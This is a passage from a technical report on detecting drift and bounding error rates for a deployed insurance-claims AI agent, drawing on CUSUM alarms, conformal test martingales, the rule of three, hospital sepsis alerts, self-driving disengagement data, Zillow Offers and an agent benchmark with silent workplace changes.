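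A more serious problem is that neither method can detect a change in the rules alone. Suppose the insurer lowers its limit for lost bags from $400 to $300, but the agent keeps using the old figure. Travellers lose the same bags and ask for the same amounts as before, so the PSI stays at zero for both claim types and claim amounts, even though the agent now overpays claims above $300.

Solozobov demonstrated this with 1.37 million loans that the US platform Lending Club had recorded over 11 years. Solozobov altered the applicants' data in one experiment, the outcomes of the loans in another, and both in a third. Altering the data raised the PSI by as much as 1.84. Altering only the outcomes did not change any of the four monitoring measures in any period, because none of them used the outcomes. A lack of warnings therefore doesn't prove that a model still works. The combined warning score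 also had the opposite problem, eventually reaching its maximum because of ordinary changes over the 11 years, without any tampering.

A change in the rules often changes the cases too. Once customers hear about the lower limit, some will stop claiming $390 for a suitcase. According to *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), a monitor can detect such mixed changes without knowing the right answers, but the insurer would have to wait for customers to react. When rules are written down, the insurer can find out sooner by monitoring the rules themselves. A short program could compare the limit the agent applied to each claim with the current limit and report any difference the same day. New kinds of forgery aren't announced in any official text, so the insurer needs other evidence to detect them.

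### Changes in the agent's behaviour

An agent leaves a record of its actions as well as its decisions. If the flight-data supplier renames a field, the share of failed lookups might jump from 1% to 10% within an hour. If a new clause is hard to apply, the agent may need 12 steps for claims that used to take 7, or it may pass more of them to staff (escalation). Where staff approve decisions before they take effect, the insurer can also count how often staff override the agent.

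These rates cover every claim, so they vary less than audit results. If the agent normally escalates 8% of its 1,000 weekly claims, the number of escalations will stay between about 63 and 97 in 19 weeks out of 20. A rise to 12% would produce about 120 escalations and be obvious in the first week.

An agent that uses an old limit for lost bags may behave normally. Its tools work, its runs take the usual time, and it has no reason to ask for help. Solozobov lists rejection rates and manual review volumes among the possible warning signs, but notes that gradual changes can stay within the range a company tolerates. Override rates are also unreliable if staff have grown passive or are using the old terms themselves.

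The agent's behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to the task, such as the supplier updating the underlying model. To tell whether the agent or the task has changed, the insurer could give the agent the same 100 old claims every week, along with the saved results of the original lookups. If the agent starts handling those claims differently, the agent has changed, but if it behaves differently only on new claims, the task has probably changed.

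Hospitals went through a sudden change of this kind during the first wave of COVID-19. The Epic Sepsis Model is a prediction model rather than an agent. It scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts from November 2019 to April 2020 and aligned the hospitals' data by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

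| Week | Patients in the hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine weeks up to and including the first case | 9,830 to 10,364 | 863 to 983 | 9% to 10% |
| One week later | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks later | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks later | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Four weeks later | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| Five weeks later | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

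One week after the first case, the number of alerts was still within its normal range, but the share of patients with alerts was not. The hospitals were emptying, so counting alerts alone would have missed the change. An alarm set at 12% of patients would have sounded a week later, though that threshold is chosen in hindsight, and individual hospitals varied more than the combined figures. The University of Michigan paused its alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient because nurses complained that there were too many.

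Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether the alerts were accurate. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. Even correct alerts could have been unhelpful, since many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections. The rise in alerts therefore showed that something had changed, but not whether the model had become worse.

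### False alarms and delay

Audits can answer that question, but 50 a week give a noisy answer. Suppose the agent's error rate is normally 2%, and a change in the task raises it to 10%. The auditors will then find an average of five mistakes a week instead of one. If the insurer sets an alarm to go off at five or more mistakes in a week, it will go off by chance about once in 300 weeks. After the jump, it has a 57% chance of going off each week, so the insurer will wait about 1.8 weeks on average. An alarm set at four or more would go off by chance about once in 56 weeks and detect the jump in about 1.3 weeks on average.

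The jump adds 80 wrong decisions a week, which cost $16,000. The average delay therefore costs about $28,000 with an alarm at five and $21,000 with an alarm at four. But with an alarm at five, about one jump in 12 will go unnoticed for three full weeks and cost at least $48,000.

The better threshold depends on how often such jumps happen and what a false alarm costs. If staff decide every claim for a week after each alarm, a false alarm costs $8,000. The lower threshold causes about three more false alarms every four years, which adds about $6,000 a year in reviews, but it saves about $7,000 each time a real jump occurs. It therefore pays for itself if the insurer expects roughly one jump a year. If staff could rule out a false alarm in a morning, the lower threshold would be worthwhile even if jumps were much rarer.

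Smaller changes can be more expensive, because they take longer to find. If the error rate rises from 2% to 5%, the extra mistakes cost only $6,000 a week, but an alarm at five takes 9.7 weeks on average to sound. The insurer would lose about $58,000, twice as much as from the larger jump. (The agent would still be slightly cheaper than staff who make mistakes on 2% of claims, but the insurer would be paying for errors that somebody could have fixed.)

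Looking at each week separately wastes information, since three mistakes in one week mean little but three mistakes in most weeks mean a lot. Page's cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), which dates from 1954, adds up the evidence. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, give the formula

*U*ᵢ = max(0, *U*ᵢ₋₁ + *X*ᵢ − μ₀ − *K*)

where *X*ᵢ is the latest observation, μ₀ is its normal average and *K* is half the smallest increase that the user wants to catch quickly. An alarm sounds when *U* passes a chosen limit. The insurer's normal average is one mistake a week. If it wants to catch a rise to three, which is the 6% error rate at which staff become cheaper, then *K* is 1. Each week it adds the number of mistakes to the running total and subtracts two, but never lets the total fall below zero. With an alarm at a total of four, weekly counts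 of 1, 3, 3, 2, 3 and 3 give totals of 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The alarm sounds in the sixth week, although no week had more than three mistakes.

| Alarm | False alarms at a 2% error rate | Delay after a jump to 10% | Cost of the delay | Delay after a rise to 5% | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five mistakes in one week | One in about 300 weeks | 1.8 weeks | $28,000 | 9.7 weeks | $58,000 |
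| Four mistakes in one week | One in 56 weeks | 1.3 weeks | $21,000 | 4.2 weeks | $25,000 |
| CUSUM total of four | One in about 620 weeks | 1.9 weeks | $30,000 | 6.9 weeks | $41,000 |

The CUSUM alarm produces half as many false alarms as the alarm at five and detects the smaller rise almost three weeks sooner, though it is slightly slower to detect the large jump. The alarm at four is faster than CUSUM but produces 11 times as many false alarms.

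No setting makes small changes quick to detect. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) uses CUSUM to catch suppliers of AI models whose quality slips after they pass an initial check, and finds that the expected delay grows with the inverse square of the slip. A slip half as large therefore takes about four times as long to detect, and if the weekly loss is also half as large, the total loss doubles. This pattern has a limit, because at some point the change is too small for anyone to want an alarm.

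Franck and colleagues write that quality-control engineers fix the normal average in advance, whereas researchers who study drift usually recalculate it from all the data so far. Recalculating is convenient when nobody knows the normal rate, but if the agent gets slightly worse every month, each month's mistakes raise the average against which the insurer judges the next month. An insurer that has decided it can accept a 2% error rate should therefore use 2% as the normal average.

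ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, suits a user who doesn't know how large a change to expect. As *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) explains, ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and, after each new one, checks whether any point splits the window into an older and a newer part with clearly different averages. If so, it reports drift and discards the older part. A single setting between 0 and 1 controls its sensitivity, and it has guarantees about both false alarms and missed changes. Like CUSUM here, it still needs audits when it tracks error rates.

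### Betting against a stable world

Unlike CUSUM, conformal test martingales don't require a known normal error rate. They assume only that if nothing has changed, the cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as a form of gambling. For each new case, the program calculates a score, such as the difference between the true answer and the prediction, and ranks it among the earlier scores. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that some ranks will come up more often than others. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so the gambler can't expect to win. The chance of ever reaching $100 is then at most 1%, so a fortune that large is strong evidence of change.

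Vovk and colleagues tested the method by training models to predict the quality ratings of white wines and then switching to red wines. With one kind of neural network, the median alarm came after 55 red wines. With a less suitable combination of model and score, the median was about 720, and at least a quarter of the runs produced no alarm. The fastest method took 29 wines, but its score measured only how much a new wine differed from the training wines, not its quality rating, so it couldn't have detected a change in how tasters rate the same wine. At 50 audits a week, 55 cases would take the insurer just over a week, though few changes in its claims will be as drastic as a switch from white wine to red.

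The method can also raise an alarm over a harmless change. Winter brings more delay claims, so the order of the insurer's cases carries information even if the agent handles every one correctly. *WATCH* (2025) addresses this with a weighted version that adapts to mild changes in the inputs. It also adds a second test on the inputs alone, which helps separate extreme input drift from rule drift. That distinction would help the insurer choose a remedy, because an agent that has never seen ski injuries needs a different fix from one with an old copy of the terms.

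Any such test can detect only changes that affect its score. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a family of changes in which the inputs and answers shift together but the scores stay the same. In these examples, the relation between inputs and answers doesn't change, so a good prediction rule stays good. Even so, the result is a reason to choose a score that reflects the kind of error the insurer cares about.

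### Detecting harm with few audits or none

Audits are expensive, and in some fields the right answers arrive late. Solozobov gives delays of 30 to 180 days for card fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to tell harmful changes from harmless ones without waiting for outcomes.

In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) present D3M, a method based on disagreement between models. D3M trains a model that can generate many slightly different versions of its own final layer, then measures how often these versions disagree with the main prediction on familiar data. Once the model is in use, D3M raises an alarm if they disagree unusually often on new cases. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on images and on medical data, including hospital records from which the model predicted whether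 a patient would die within 14 days. They report that D3M raises few false alarms after harmless changes and detects harmful ones about as well as existing methods.

The guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data change and how the right answers relate to the inputs. If the inputs stay the same and only the rules change, the versions will disagree no more than before. An insurer that rents an agent may also be unable to change the model's final layer. It could run a different model on the same claims and count disagreements, but two models with the same outdated terms may agree on every wrong answer.

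*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second AI model to check the cases that nobody has audited, and uses the audited cases to correct that model's bias. Suppose the checker marks 8% of the insurer's 950 unaudited decisions as wrong. Among the 50 audited decisions, it marks 4% as wrong, but staff find that 6% are. The checker's rate was two percentage points too low there, so the method in its simplest form adds two points to the 8% and estimates an overall error rate of 10%. If the checker is poor, the corrected estimate is still right on average, but it may be little more precise than an estimate from the audits alone. The audited cases must be a random sample from the same period, and the auditors must know the current rules.

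The gain in speed was modest. In a test with a language model answering questions, the true error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The combined method sounded an alarm at about step 500, and a method that used only the audited answers did so at about step 530. In a test with images, the corresponding delays were about 160 and 200 steps, while a method with no audited answers didn't sound an alarm during the test. A better checking model cut the average time to an alarm in the question-answering test from 509 steps with the weakest checker to 450 with the strongest.

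### Monitoring in hospitals and official guidance

Researchers who study medical agents seem to have given monitoring little attention. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) reviewed 49 studies published between October 2023 and June 2025, and about 98% included no way to detect or correct drift. Many of these were research systems, so the figure may be weak evidence of what hospitals do with agents in daily use. But a hospital that copies a published design will usually have to add its own monitoring.

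A later evaluation shows why a hospital should monitor more than the number of alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covers 31,951 hospital stays, of which 3.3% involved sepsis. At the chosen threshold, the model caught 62% of the sepsis cases and gave about six false alerts for every true one. If such a model began to miss half the cases it now catches, the number of patients with an alert would fall by only about 7%. The hospital probably wouldn't notice the missed cases unless it checked which patients actually had sepsis.

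Official guidance is at an early stage. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It divides monitoring into six areas, including security, legal compliance and whether a system still works as intended. In that last area, it lists detecting drift and the shortage of reliable right answers to check outputs against as obstacles, and choosing baselines and alarm levels as a gap. One participant asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" Participants also thought that organisations made too little use of the usage data their systems already record.

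NIST's document reports problems and opinions but doesn't recommend an alarm level or an audit schedule. An insurer can work out the right number of audits from its own costs, as in the table of alarms above. Rao and colleagues record the view that monitoring depends heavily on the particular use, which suggests that a universal number would have limited value.

### Why a calm record is not enough

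For nine weeks before COVID-19 arrived, the share of patients with a sepsis alert stayed within about half a percentage point of 9%. An analyst could have used those weeks to calculate how much the share varied by chance, but not how far a new disease could move it. Similarly, a year of good audits can put an upper limit on the agent's error rate under the current terms, but it can't show whether an airline is about to collapse.

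As with the counts in the operating envelope, a record that shows no change may just mean that a rare change hasn't happened yet. Such a record can even delay an alarm. Zhang and colleagues monitor the average error rate since the start because they want to detect lasting deterioration. Suppose the insurer does the same and tolerates an average of up to 6%. If the error rate jumped to 10% after a year at 2%, the average would take another 52 weeks to reach 6%. Starting a new average at each revision of the terms would shorten the delay to at most 13 weeks, which is still far too slow. Conformal martingales have a similar weakness, since the imaginary gambler loses money while nothing changes and must win it back before an alarm can sound. Vovk and colleagues recommend switching, after the early stages, to a CUSUM version, which compares the gambler's current fortune with its lowest earlier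 point.

The operating envelope includes the date of the next revision, so the insurer can also plan extra audits around it. In the first week after each revision, it could audit 100 decisions instead of 50 and set the alarm at seven mistakes. It would then catch a jump to a 10% error rate in that week 88% of the time, compared with 57% if it audited 50 decisions and set the alarm at five. The extra audits would cost $1,600 a year and save about $9,000 each time a revision caused such a jump.

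## Reading the record of past failures

The insurer can audit its own agent only once the agent has started work. Before then, the insurer can study how agents and similar systems have failed. A count of failures means little without the exposure, which is the amount of work (measured in decisions, hours or miles) in which the failures occurred. Forty wrong decisions in a week would be a bad result for an insurer with 1,000 claims but a very good one for a company with ten million.

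### Why counts need exposure

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) analysed 479 disengagements at four companies between December 2017 and November 2019.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change in the rate per month | Distinguishable from no change? |
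|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% | No |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% | Yes |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% | Yes |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% | No |

Waymo had the most disengagements of the four companies and Pony AI the fewest. Waymo's total was high because it drove about 2.7 million miles, while Zoox drove roughly 100,000. Per mile, Waymo had the fewest disengagements, and Zoox's rate was about seven times as high.

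Even with the mileage, it is easy to see a trend that isn't there. The usual model for counts, the Poisson model, assumes that events happen independently, which limits how much monthly counts should vary. Under that model, Waymo's disengagement rate seemed to be falling, with a slope of −0.021 and a standard error of 0.011. But Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as the model allows, which can happen when disengagements come in clusters. Pan and colleagues therefore multiplied the standard error by the square root of 2.03, raising it to 0.016. That put the slope only 1.3 standard errors from zero, which could easily happen if the rate never changed. They recommend that a company in this position keep monitoring and not report progress. The declines at Cruise and Pony AI held after the same correction.

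These figures come from test drives seven years ago, so they don't show how safe such cars are now. Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of danger, because a safety driver who doesn't notice a hazard won't take over.

Public collections of AI failures rarely record how much the systems were used. The AI Incident Database, for example, gathers reports of harm, mostly from the news, but nobody reports the times the same systems worked properly. If reports about agents doubled in a year while companies used agents three times as much, the failure rate would have fallen by a third. The reports might also have doubled because journalists became more interested. Pan and colleagues use such narratives only to classify causes and don't calculate rates from them.

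Knowing what caused a failure is still valuable because the insurer can check which conditions in its operating envelope could lead to the same failure. In one well-known case, Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares. Pan and colleagues also describe a hypothetical maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, which a technician follows because it looks current. The outdated procedure corresponds to last quarter's policy terms, so the insurer should check whether its agent's search tool can still find them. If a case matches none of the listed conditions, the envelope may be missing one.

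The collections are much weaker on failures that nobody notices. An agent that overpays every hotel claim by $60 is unlikely to make the news. Pan and colleagues also write that the field still lacks a repository that links the failures of working agents to their exposure and software versions. The insurer will therefore need its own record, which could list the date, the edition of the terms, the model version, the type of claim and the cost of any mistake for each audited decision.

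### What a clean record proves

Suppose the auditors find no mistakes at all. The agent's true error rate could still be above zero, and the insurer can calculate how far above. If the agent gets a share *p* of claims wrong, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of finding none in *n* audited claims is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The insurer wants the error rate at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

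(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* checked cases include no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Between two revisions of the terms, the insurer audits 650 claims. If all 650 decisions are right, the insurer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.46%. The rate may be far lower, but 650 audits can't show that. The confidence level assumes that the insurer chose the agent before seeing the results. If a supplier tested 20 agents that each had an error rate of 0.46%, it could expect one of them to produce a clean record by luck, and might show the insurer only that one.

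Only the 650 audited decisions count toward the bound on the error rate. The agent decides 13,000 claims in those 13 weeks, but nobody has checked the other 12,350, even if no one has complained about them. Dividing three by 13,000 would therefore give a bound of 0.023%, which is 20 times too low. If the auditors overlook one error in five, the correct bound rises from 0.46% to 0.58%.

Clustering weakens the evidence further. Misreading one strike announcement could cause 30 wrong decisions in one morning. If the variance of the insurer's weekly error counts is twice what it would be for independent errors, as it was for Waymo's disengagements, 650 audits carry about as much information as 325 independent ones, and the bound doubles to 0.92%. A record with no errors can't show how errors would cluster, so the insurer has to judge this from what it knows about its claims.

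### The limit set by the interval between changes

To show an error rate below 0.1%, the insurer would need 3,000 clean audits. At 50 a week that takes 60 weeks, and the terms will change four times in the meantime. In general, an organisation that audits *r* cases a week and has *T* weeks between changes can't show an error rate below about 3/(*rT*) from that period alone. A better agent doesn't lower this limit, because it already assumes that every audit is clean.

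| Time between changes | Audits at 50 a week | Lowest error rate that a clean record can show | Weekly audits needed to show 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 50 | 6% | 3,000 |
| 4 weeks | 200 | 1.5% | 750 |
| 13 weeks | 650 | 0.46% | 231 |
| 1 year | 2,600 | 0.12% | 58 |
| 5 years | 13,000 | 0.02% | 12 |

If the terms changed every week, the insurer couldn't show 0.1% even by auditing every claim, since it receives only 1,000 a week. If they changed every 13 weeks, it would need 231 audits a week, which would cost about $75,000 a year more than it spends now. But the proof would be complete only on the day the terms changed. To finish the proof in four weeks and use it for the other nine, the insurer would have to audit 750 claims a week during those four weeks, which is three quarters of the reviews the agent was supposed to replace.

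The insurer can't demonstrate an error rate of 0.1% between revisions, but it doesn't need to, since the agent is cheaper than staff at any error rate below 6%. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time will make mistakes that the auditors find, so the insurer needs a version of the rule that allows for failures. The 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. Three mistakes in 150 audits therefore give an upper bound of 5.2%, and the insurer can expect to reach roughly that point three weeks after each revision, well before the next one.

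Self-driving cars were an early example of this problem. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. US roads had about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles at the time, so by the rule of three a fleet would have needed about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was as safe as human drivers. Estimating its death rate to within 20% would have taken 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. According to GlobalSpec, no developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone couldn't prove that a car was safe enough to sell.

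Self-driving cars have covered far more miles since then. By mid-2025, Waymo alone had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver, and its published comparisons showed far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have in the same cities. That was ample mileage for judging injuries, but still less than the rule of three requires for deaths.

Some engineers think the 400-year figure was always misleading. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Strigini 2025), an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, one participant points out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability, replies that the calculation was about whether to allow mass use, and 100,000 cars would already be mass use. The insurer's problem is similar but easier, because it can collect evidence by letting the agent make small,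 correctable decisions, whereas a carmaker can't responsibly wait for deaths to learn how safe its cars are.

### When older evidence still counts

The mileage calculation assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same, which Strigini agrees is normally wrong. Taken literally, the assumption would force the insurer to discard all its audits every 13 weeks. That is too strict, because most revisions leave most claims untouched.

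Suppose a revision adds a clause that affects 2% of claims, or 20 a week. The insurer already has 2,500 clean audits of claims that the clause doesn't affect, which put the error rate on those claims below 0.12%. It can audit all 20 affected claims each week for $160. After five weeks without a mistake, it has 100 clean audits under the new clause and a bound of 3% for those claims. The bound for all claims together is then

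0.98 × 0.12% + 0.02 × 3% ≈ 0.18%

Confidence in the combined figure is at least 90%, not 95%, because either bound could be wrong. If the insurer had discarded its old evidence and audited 50 random claims a week, it would have had only 250 audits after five weeks and a bound of 1.2%.

This works only if the new clause doesn't change how the agent handles the other claims. The agent reads the terms as a whole, so new wording about strikes might change how it interprets an older paragraph about missed connections. The insurer should therefore continue to audit some of the other claims at random. If mistakes appear among them, the old evidence no longer applies.

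When a revision rewrites the whole document, the insurer can't separate the claims this way. It could instead count each old audit as a fraction of a new one. If each old audit counts as 25% of a new one, 2,600 of them count as 650 new audits and halve the bound that a clean quarter alone would give. But the insurer would have to choose that fraction by judging how similar the old and new terms are, because the audits don't show it.

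Strigini describes a more general approach, which is to start with some confidence based on how a system was designed and tested, and then ask how much its operating record should add. Bev Littlewood and Strigini applied this to airliners in 1993. To support a claimed accident rate of one in a billion flight hours, the rule of three would require three billion hours without an accident, so the limited flying before certification adds almost nothing to the confidence engineers already had. Later work by Strigini's group allows for changes in a car or its use, but Strigini writes that strong claims remain hard to prove. The insurer's target is much less demanding, so a few weeks of audits can add a lot of confidence.

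Suppose the agent has worked for two years, decided 104,000 claims, and come through all eight revisions without a jump in errors. To judge whether the next revision will cause a jump, the insurer should count revisions rather than claims, so it has only eight observations. If *q* is the chance that a revision causes a jump, solving (1 − *q*)⁸ = 0.05 gives *q* = 0.31, so the chance of a jump at the next revision could still be as high as 31%. Deciding more claims between revisions doesn't reduce that figure.

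### When the agent itself changes

A supplier's update to the model also breaks the assumption that the system stays the same. Pan and colleagues write that evidence expires when the model, its reference documents or its tools change. They treat each update as a repair, so an organisation should record the new version, repeat the tests and compare failures per unit of exposure between the old and new versions.

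Updates can shorten the usable record. If the supplier updates the model every 8 weeks and the insurer revises its terms every 13, the agent or the task will change ten times a year. The longest stretch without a change will be 8 weeks, enough for 400 audits and a bound of 0.75%. The insurer could instead ask the supplier to keep the old model available, and switch models only on the day the terms change. The count would then restart four times a year. But if errors rise after a joint change, the insurer will need its weekly test on old claims to tell whether the model or the terms caused the increase.

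Waiting also has a drawback if the new model is better, but it will be hard to show from the audits that it is. Suppose the auditors find 13 mistakes in 650 audits before an update and 6 in 650 afterwards. The observed error rate has fallen by more than half, yet two equally good models would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six.

Agents that keep notes on past cases are a harder problem because their behaviour can change every day. Pan and colleagues would treat every lasting change a system makes to its own configuration as a separate repair. If the insurer applied that rule strictly to everyday notes, it would have only one day of evidence at a time. It would be more practical to let the agent use only staff-approved notes and to add new ones on the same day as the revised terms.

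### Zillow Offers

The US property website Zillow lost hundreds of millions of dollars after relying on a record from conditions that didn't last. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, which bought homes directly from owners, renovated them lightly and resold them. Human analysts helped set the prices alongside an algorithm, so the business wasn't an AI agent in the present sense. But it made thousands of costly decisions based on forecasts, and the company published detailed figures on the results.

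Zillow had to predict what a home would sell for three to six months later. On Zillow's (2021) third-quarter earnings call, its chief executive, Rich Barton, said the company had used historical data and many simulations to set a target of staying within two percentage points of breaking even. In the second quarter of 2021, it made 5.76% on the homes it sold, before interest. For the fourth quarter, it expected to lose 5% to 7%.

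The profitable quarter should have worried Zillow too. House prices were rising at an unprecedented rate, so homes sold for more than the company had forecast. A result almost three times the upper limit was evidence that the forecasts were failing, even though the error happened to make money. According to GeekWire, Barton told investors in August that the business "continues to accelerate", and Zillow bought more than twice as many homes in the third quarter as in the second.

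An insurer could make the same mistake with good audit results. If its agent normally has a 2% error rate, the chance of finding no mistakes in six weeks of audits is about 0.2%. The agent might have improved, but the auditors might also have stopped noticing a certain kind of error. The insurer should investigate before it gives the agent more work.

By autumn the housing market had cooled. Fortune (2021) reported that sales of homes under $250,000 were level with the previous year in May but down 23% in September. Zillow learned how good a purchase was only when it resold the home, and by then it had bought many more. GeekWire reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032, which raised the number it owned from 3,142 to 9,790, so it did not yet know how most of its recent purchases had turned out.

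Asking prices were an earlier warning sign. Just before Zillow announced in November that it would close the business, analysts at KeyBanc examined 650 of its homes and found that 66% were on sale for less than Zillow had paid, by an average of 4.5%. In the third quarter, Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million, and its Homes division lost $422 million. The division lost $881 million over the whole year, according to Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator. The change in the market did not cause all of this loss, since the division had also lost $320 million in 2020.

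The insurer faces a similar delay with fraud. If it takes eight weeks to find out that an airline letter was forged, an audit that looks clean may later turn out to be wrong. At the end of a 13-week period, only the audits from the first five weeks are final. Those 250 audits give a bound of 1.2% instead of 0.46%.

A further problem with Zillow's record was that homeowners decided which offers became purchases. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, studied companies that make quick offers based on algorithms. They argue that owners often know things an algorithm can't easily capture, such as the view or the state of the neighbour's house. Owners tend to refuse offers on homes that are better than their data suggests and accept offers on homes that are worse, a problem economists call adverse selection. In their model, when homes sell very quickly,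 most owners of good homes stop selling to these companies.

Suppose a company makes offers on 100 homes. Half are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low, so a test of the algorithm on all 100 homes would find no bias. Nine owners accept an offer that is too high, and one accepts an offer that is too low because of an urgent move. The company overpays by $180,000 on the nine and underpays by $20,000 on the one, for a net overpayment of $160,000, or $16,000 per home bought. The 10% acceptance rate is realistic, since Barton said that only about 10% of serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer sold their home to it. The other numbers are invented.

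Investors blame a change in how Zillow set its prices. They allege that Zillow wanted to catch up with its competitors and let managers raise the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, according to the court order in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2024). Amit Seru, a finance professor who worked on the study of adverse selection, also says in *Flip Flop* (Kiger, 2021) that Zillow bid more than its own model predicted for standard homes. On a home worth $390,000, a 7% increase comes to about $27,000, close to the roughly $30,000 per home that Kiger says Zillow wrote down. If managers often added that much, the algorithm may deserve less of the blame than Barton gave it. Zillow agreed in October 2026 to pay $212.5 million to settle the investors' lawsuit (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*), but the settlement still needs a court's approval and doesn't establish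 that the allegations are true.

The same kinds of selection can distort an insurer's record. Customers whom the agent wrongly refuses may appeal, but customers whom it overpays rarely complain, so a record based on appeals will contain almost no overpayments. Random audits avoid this problem. If a pilot lets customers choose between the agent and a member of staff, weak claims will go to whichever is more lenient. Assigning claims at random prevents this. If the agent starts passing 20% of claims to staff instead of 8%, its error rate may fall because it decides only the easier claims, so the insurer should report the escalation rate next to the error rate.

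### Near misses and rare disasters

Severe failures are usually too rare to count, so engineers often count milder ones. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle* (2016), the safety engineer Peter Bishop suggested judging self-driving cars by crashes instead of deaths. He reasoned that seat belts and airbags will continue to stop most crashes from killing anyone, whoever is driving. If crashes are the measure, about one million miles would be enough to show that a car is at least as safe as a human driver, and a fleet of 100 cars could drive that far in a year.

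The insurer can also count near misses, such as wrong payments that a two-day hold stops in time. If one mistake in 200 would cost more than $10,000, and the agent makes 20 mistakes a week, the insurer should expect such a loss about every ten weeks. But this estimate depends on the ratio of one in 200, which can change. A gang that forges expensive medical bills might make severe mistakes ten times as common while barely changing the total number. Pan and colleagues similarly warn against combining disengagements with collisions without an explicit model of how severe each is.

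One definition of risk is the probability of a failure multiplied by its average severity. Many agents have mostly harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. For these agents, the average severity in a short record will usually be too low, because the record probably doesn't include a catastrophe yet.

The rule of three gives a quick way to judge whether a clean record is good enough. A clean record is still compatible with three failures in the next period of the same length, so one can multiply the cost of one failure by three. For the insurer, three failures in 650 audited claims correspond to 60 in all 13,000, which would cost $12,000 a quarter. The agent saves $104,000 in reviews over the same period, so the insurer can easily accept that loss.

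The company with the helpdesk agent would get a very different answer for password resets. Suppose the agent handles 20 resets a week and lets in no impostors for a year. That record would still be consistent with three impostors the following year, who would cost the company $150,000 at $50,000 each. To show a rate below one impostor in ten years, the company would need 30 years of resets without an impostor, but its identity check changes about once a year. This is another reason to leave the check to an ordinary program.

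## Testing the agent on changes before it starts work

If the insurer waits for its terms to be revised, it can see how the agent handles a revision only four times a year. It can learn faster by deliberately making changes in a copy of its systems before the agent decides any real claims. Several research groups ran tests like this in 2026, and their results suggest what an organisation should look for in its own tests.

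In earlier work from 2025, METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, reported that agents did worse on less structured, "messier" tasks. METR also noted that real work often involves changing environments, other agents, limited resources and a need for high reliability, which its own tasks mostly lacked. Because a task can be messy in any of these ways, the effect of change alone couldn't be determined from the finding. In the newer studies, researchers change one thing at a time and compare the agent's results before and after.

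### Silent changes in 18 simulated workplaces

*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents ReScopeBench, which tests agents in 18 simulated workplaces, including a clinic, a railway ticket office and a robot delivery service. In each workplace, an agent works through 16, 24 or 32 tasks in a row. It starts out knowing only what its tools do, so it has to find out where things are and which rules apply. It can write notes for later tasks.

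One to three times in each series, the researchers changed something just before a task without telling the agent. In the clinic, for example, they changed which patients needed an in-person appointment. The agent could discover every change through its tools, but lookups used up a limited budget, so it couldn't re-check everything before each task. The researchers ran each series twice, once letting the agent keep its notes and once wiping them after every task. The table shows five of the 20 models they tested, with scores out of 100.

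| Model | Average without notes | Average with notes | First task affected by a change | Share of needed corrections in the notes after that task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26 | 81 | 50 | 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 26 | 78 | 42 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 | 75 | 47 | 33% |
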